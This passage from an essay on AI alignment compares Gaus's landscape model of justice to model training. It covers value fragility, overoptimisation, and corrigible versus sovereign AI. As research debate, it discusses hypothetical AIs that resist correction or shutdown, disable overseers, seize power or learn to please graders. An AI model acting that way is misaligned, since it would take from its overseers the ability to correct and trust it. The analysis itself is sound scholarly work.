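| Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Vote | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | Unknown |
| Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 (ideal) |

In the ideal society, people vote on public goods, but introducing that vote alone lowers justice from 50 to 40, because the rich may control the vote while the market sets incomes. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes raises justice to 60 but moves society away from the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice" and argues that it becomes almost certain as the number of institutions and interactions grows.

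Wiens (2017) explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* that the argument depends on how rugged the landscape is. If justice has a single peak, people can reach it by making one improvement after another, without knowing where it is. If the landscape is completely rugged, even similar societies can differ greatly in justice, so an ideal is useful only to people who can judge every society precisely. People need an ideal to guide them only in a moderately rugged landscape, where they can recognise nearby improvements but a series of them may lead away from the highest peak.

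Wiens objects that Gaus assumes each society has a numerical justice score without explaining how anyone would justify the score. The scores in the table are illustrations, so they show only how a society could get stuck. Gaus does cite fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules making up real institutions depend strongly on one another. But we can't tell from this work how many peaks justice has or how low they are.

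The neighbour rule matters here too. Gaus mentions another view, in which the same five societies are arranged so that their scores run 40, 50, 60, unknown, 100. Putting incomes under a bureaucracy is then both an improvement and a step towards the ideal. If distance means the number of institutions that would have to change, the society that scores 60 and the present one are both three changes from the ideal.

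Gaus's argument is as much a warning against large changes as against small ones. He doubts that anyone can judge how just a very different society would be, and expects people to revise their ideal as they approach it. He therefore doesn't conclude that societies should accept losses now to reach a distant ideal. He recommends an "Open Society", in which people with different views of justice can learn from one another.

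### From societies to model parameters

A society has to live through every state on its way to the ideal, but a model in training doesn't have to recommend each of those states. As in the ten-option row, a model that always recommends the society scoring 60 can raise its average score by shifting a little probability directly to the ideal, provided the grader scores the ideal correctly. The model's policy therefore isn't a local optimum among policies that can mix options freely, even if the society it recommends is a local optimum among societies.

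Training may still fail to make that shift, because of poor sampling or the way parameters determine behaviour, but those obstacles have little to do with human values. So we can't infer the number of peaks among parameters from the number among states.

Training also optimises the proxy, which may peak in different places from true value. A proxy that counted how many institutions match the ideal would have a single peak, at the ideal, even though justice would fall on the way there. A bad proxy could also create peaks where true value has none.

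The landscape of states matters more when a system earns its reward by changing the world gradually, like a recommendation service whose users would have to break a habit. Even then, a system that plans ahead can leave a local peak. Suppose the unknown society scores 70 and each move along the original row takes one period. Staying at the society that scores 60 earns 60 in every period, while crossing to the ideal earns 50, 40, 70 and then 100 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth more (120 against 112.5), but with a factor of 0.6, crossing is worth more (about 153 against 150).

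Such a planner needs accurate predictions about societies that nobody has seen. Training that only reinforces successful behaviour would have to try the whole route to a better optimum before it could reinforce it. Training a network is a local search, but developers can also restart it, change its data or compare several runs. The general argument is strongest where they can't easily do this because each trial changes people's lives.

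### Whether feedback can reveal a better peak

The score alone doesn't show whether a search has reached the best peak, but people and models may have other information. Gaus argues that any single view of justice is "apt to get stuck at poor local optima" and that other views can help. A second group may predict the effects of a reform better, or may see similarity between two societies where the first group sees a large distance. If the groups accept every improvement either can find, they get stuck only at societies that both see as peaks.

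This works only if the groups can understand each other. Gaus warns that people with very different views often find each other's proposals barely intelligible, but he hopes intermediaries can still pass ideas between them. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian might never listen to each other, but a Catholic scientist could engage with the Christian, and a broad-minded secular scientist could engage with both the Catholic and the atheist.

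Language models have also learned from text by people with many different views. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that developers therefore had something close to the explicit account of human values that earlier writers had expected to be hard to produce. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, likewise argues that language models represent human values well, at least as people express them in language. If so, fine-tuning only has to give those values priority over the other things the model has learned, rather than specify them from scratch.

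Yudkowsky and others reply that a model can understand human values without being motivated by them. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Yudkowsky writes that "when you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions". A model with wrong values can still predict the world accurately, so nothing in the world corrects those values. On this view, a model that has acquired half of human values is under no special pressure to acquire the rest.

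Critics of that reply point out that training can correct a model's mistakes. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will score badly if its graders think it should lie to protect someone from a murderer, and it can then learn the exception. But training corrects only the mistakes that graders notice, and experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model can instead learn to follow the grader.

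A model that represents human values is still useful if it isn't motivated by them, because developers can ask it to compare distant options or use it as a grader. This weakens the claim that feedback can't reveal a better peak, but using the model in these ways increases the risk of overoptimisation. Suppose a model judges the 80 alternatives to the present society, each of which is really worth 50. If its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, the highest of its 80 scores would average about 98, so a mediocre society would look almost ideal. Millidge accepts that overoptimisation is still a danger and suggests that AI systems should represent their uncertainty and act conservatively.

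### Fragility under strong optimisation

Yudkowsky's future of one endlessly repeated happy experience is also his best-known example of fragile value. An AI with every human value except boredom might create such a future. It could still explore at first to find the best experience, but it would have no reason to continue once it had found one.

The AI in this example has reached the global optimum of the wrong goal, so it hasn't stalled. Fragility is therefore an argument about overoptimisation, like the theorem on omitted attributes. It requires a search good enough to reach the extremes, while the general argument about stalls requires a search too weak to reach them. Both can apply to the same project at different times, but evidence for fragility isn't evidence that training will get stuck.

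Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions several steps of the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. According to *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, she thinks small differences in values may not be catastrophic, and AI systems may learn human values well enough, just as they have learned what faces look like without leaving out essential parts such as noses. Carlsmith also notes her observation that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of error. Each removes a whole component, such as boredom, consciousness or contact with reality, whereas a learned approximation might get many things slightly wrong without leaving any out.

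The face comparison depends on what the system does with its knowledge. Image generators trained on photographs can draw convincing faces. But when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates a unit in a vision network, the result can be noise and strange repeating patterns. An approximation of human values might therefore be safe in a model that imitates typical good outcomes but dangerous in a system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome.

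Turner made a similar point in response to an earlier essay by Grace. He argued that fragility measures sensitivity, so asking whether value is fragile makes little sense without specifying what changes and what happens afterwards. A small error in a goal may ruin the outcome if a powerful maximiser pursues it, but may do little harm in a quantilizer. An error in the training data is a different kind of change, because training may correct or magnify it.

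The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Suppose that, near the best state, true value is

100 − 50a² − 0.5b²

where a and b measure how far two features are from their ideal levels. An error of 1 in b costs half a point, and an error of 1 in a costs 50. Anyone who claims that a small error is harmless, or disastrous, needs to know which features it affects and how far the system can change them. The formula also has only one peak, so value can be very sensitive to error without giving a local search anywhere to get stuck.

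Carlsmith tests fragility by applying it to people. Some of his friends would be happy to repeat an ideal experience forever, so by Yudkowsky's standard their values would ruin the future too. Two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might consider the other's ideal universe nearly worthless. Even a person's future self could fail that standard after reading a book or falling in love. People might agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith points out that this is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

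One could accept the conclusion and trust nobody with unlimited power. But Carlsmith's examples show how extreme the test is. The test is what would happen if a person became superintelligent, turned their values into a consistent formula and rearranged the universe to maximise it. People with different values can live together under less extreme conditions, so failing this test doesn't show that an AI would be dangerous in every role.

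### Human values as a product of imperfect learning

According to the general argument, imperfect local learning is likely to miss human values, but the AI researcher Quintin Pope points out that such learning produced those values in the first place. The brain has reward signals for things such as sweet food, but most people don't simply maximise them. In his view, people acquired their values because they didn't fully optimise their built-in rewards. Someone who had would be more like the rats that kept pressing a button to stimulate their brains.

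In Pope's theory, as Turner describes it, many fairly simple brain circuits come to care about different things and bargain with each other. On this account, human values look complex because of these bargains, and they may tolerate changes in how much influence each circuit has. Turner imagines someone who grew up with the usual rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped. He expects that this person and their unaltered self could get along, with rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another.

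Critics reply that a process that once produced human values needn't produce them again. A gun that has fired one bullet can fire another, but the second bullet is unlikely to hit the first. The same kind of learning, starting from different rewards and experiences, could give an AI values that suit AIs and disregard people. Turner answers that Pope proposes to identify and reproduce the part of human learning that matters, rather than repeat evolution and hope for the best. That would require a correct theory of how people form values and a way to confirm it.

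Pope's argument counts against the assumption that alignment requires reaching the global maximum of some reward. If he is right, a search that reached that maximum could miss human values altogether, and one that stopped earlier might come closer to them.

### The best outcome and a good enough one

People may want AI to bring about the best possible future, or to produce acceptable results that they can still change. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* connects these aims to Yudkowsky's distinction between two kinds of AI. People could let a *sovereign* AI optimise the whole future without ever correcting it. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect values but doesn't resist correction, including being switched off or having its values changed.

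Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign AI would need almost exactly the right values and that current training methods probably wouldn't provide them. But he argues that developers should aim for an AI that safely follows instructions, because that goal leaves more room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes some mistakes that no person would. Similarly, a corrigible AI has to behave well only in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one, and developers can limit its opportunities to do harm.

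Such an AI would judge its current action by whether it follows the instructions. It wouldn't try to maximise the number of instructions it followed over time, a goal that could give it a reason to avoid being switched off. Carlsmith compares it to a person who refuses to tell a lie now, even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. The AI might still pursue a long-term result, such as making money, but only because an instruction required it.

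Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, recognises that an AI told to make money without breaking the law may look for the most profitable harmful plan that is still legal. He also recognises that strange motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop an AI smarter than people from seizing power, but he is more hopeful about less capable systems that could help with safety research.

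A discussion on Arbital's page suggests why the complexity of values may matter less under this standard. One commenter argues that people should avoid choosing a goal irrevocably even if their values are simple. If everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they still couldn't be sure they had specified that goal correctly. A reply points out that complexity remains a problem if it also affects ordinary requests. People might struggle to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars, or to pause when someone presses the pause button.

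In 2017 the researcher Paul Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. An AI that mostly wants to help its overseers will also want them to find and correct its faults, so it should become more corrigible over time. If each round of correction halves the remaining error, an error of 10% falls below 0.1% after seven rounds. Ordinary values don't have this property, since caring about beauty doesn't make an AI want to learn to care about friendship.

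Christiano describes a search in which people find the AI's faults with the AI's help, so his basin isn't a basin of the training reward. Ordinary reward training could push the AI away from corrigibility if graders preferred answers that hid its faults. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about the basin, because an AI with long-term goals can usually achieve more of them by avoiding correction. He and Christiano disagree partly about whether training will produce such goals and whether other motives can outweigh them.

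The general argument therefore needs different premises for each standard:

| Premise | To show that AI misses the best outcome | To show that AI misses a good enough, correctable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks | What training climbs has at least one inferior peak | What training climbs has peaks that are unacceptable to people |
| Starting point | Training starts outside the basin of the best peak | Training starts outside the basin of every acceptable peak |
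| Feedback | People can't find the better peak | People can't tell that the result is bad, or can't correct it |

An example shows how much harder the premises in the last column are to establish. The NK landscape that Reia and Fontanari studied had 296 peaks. If only the highest is acceptable, the other 295 are failures. If 80% of the maximum is good enough, and the peaks' scores are spread evenly around their average of 81% of the maximum, about half are acceptable. Five independent starts, each with an even chance of reaching an acceptable peak, would find at least one 97% of the time, though the developers would still have to recognise it.

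Nobody knows the corresponding figures for human values. Some bad outcomes could also make correction impossible, for example if an AI disabled its overseers or, like the happiness maximiser, changed people until they no longer objected. A low peak that people can recognise and leave is less dangerous than a higher one that removes their ability to do so.

In her earlier essay, Grace treats the problem as a race between the growth of AI's influence and people's ability to correct its faults. If harm is proportional to an AI system's influence multiplied by its remaining error, and the influence doubles every year, people have to halve the error every year to keep the harm constant.
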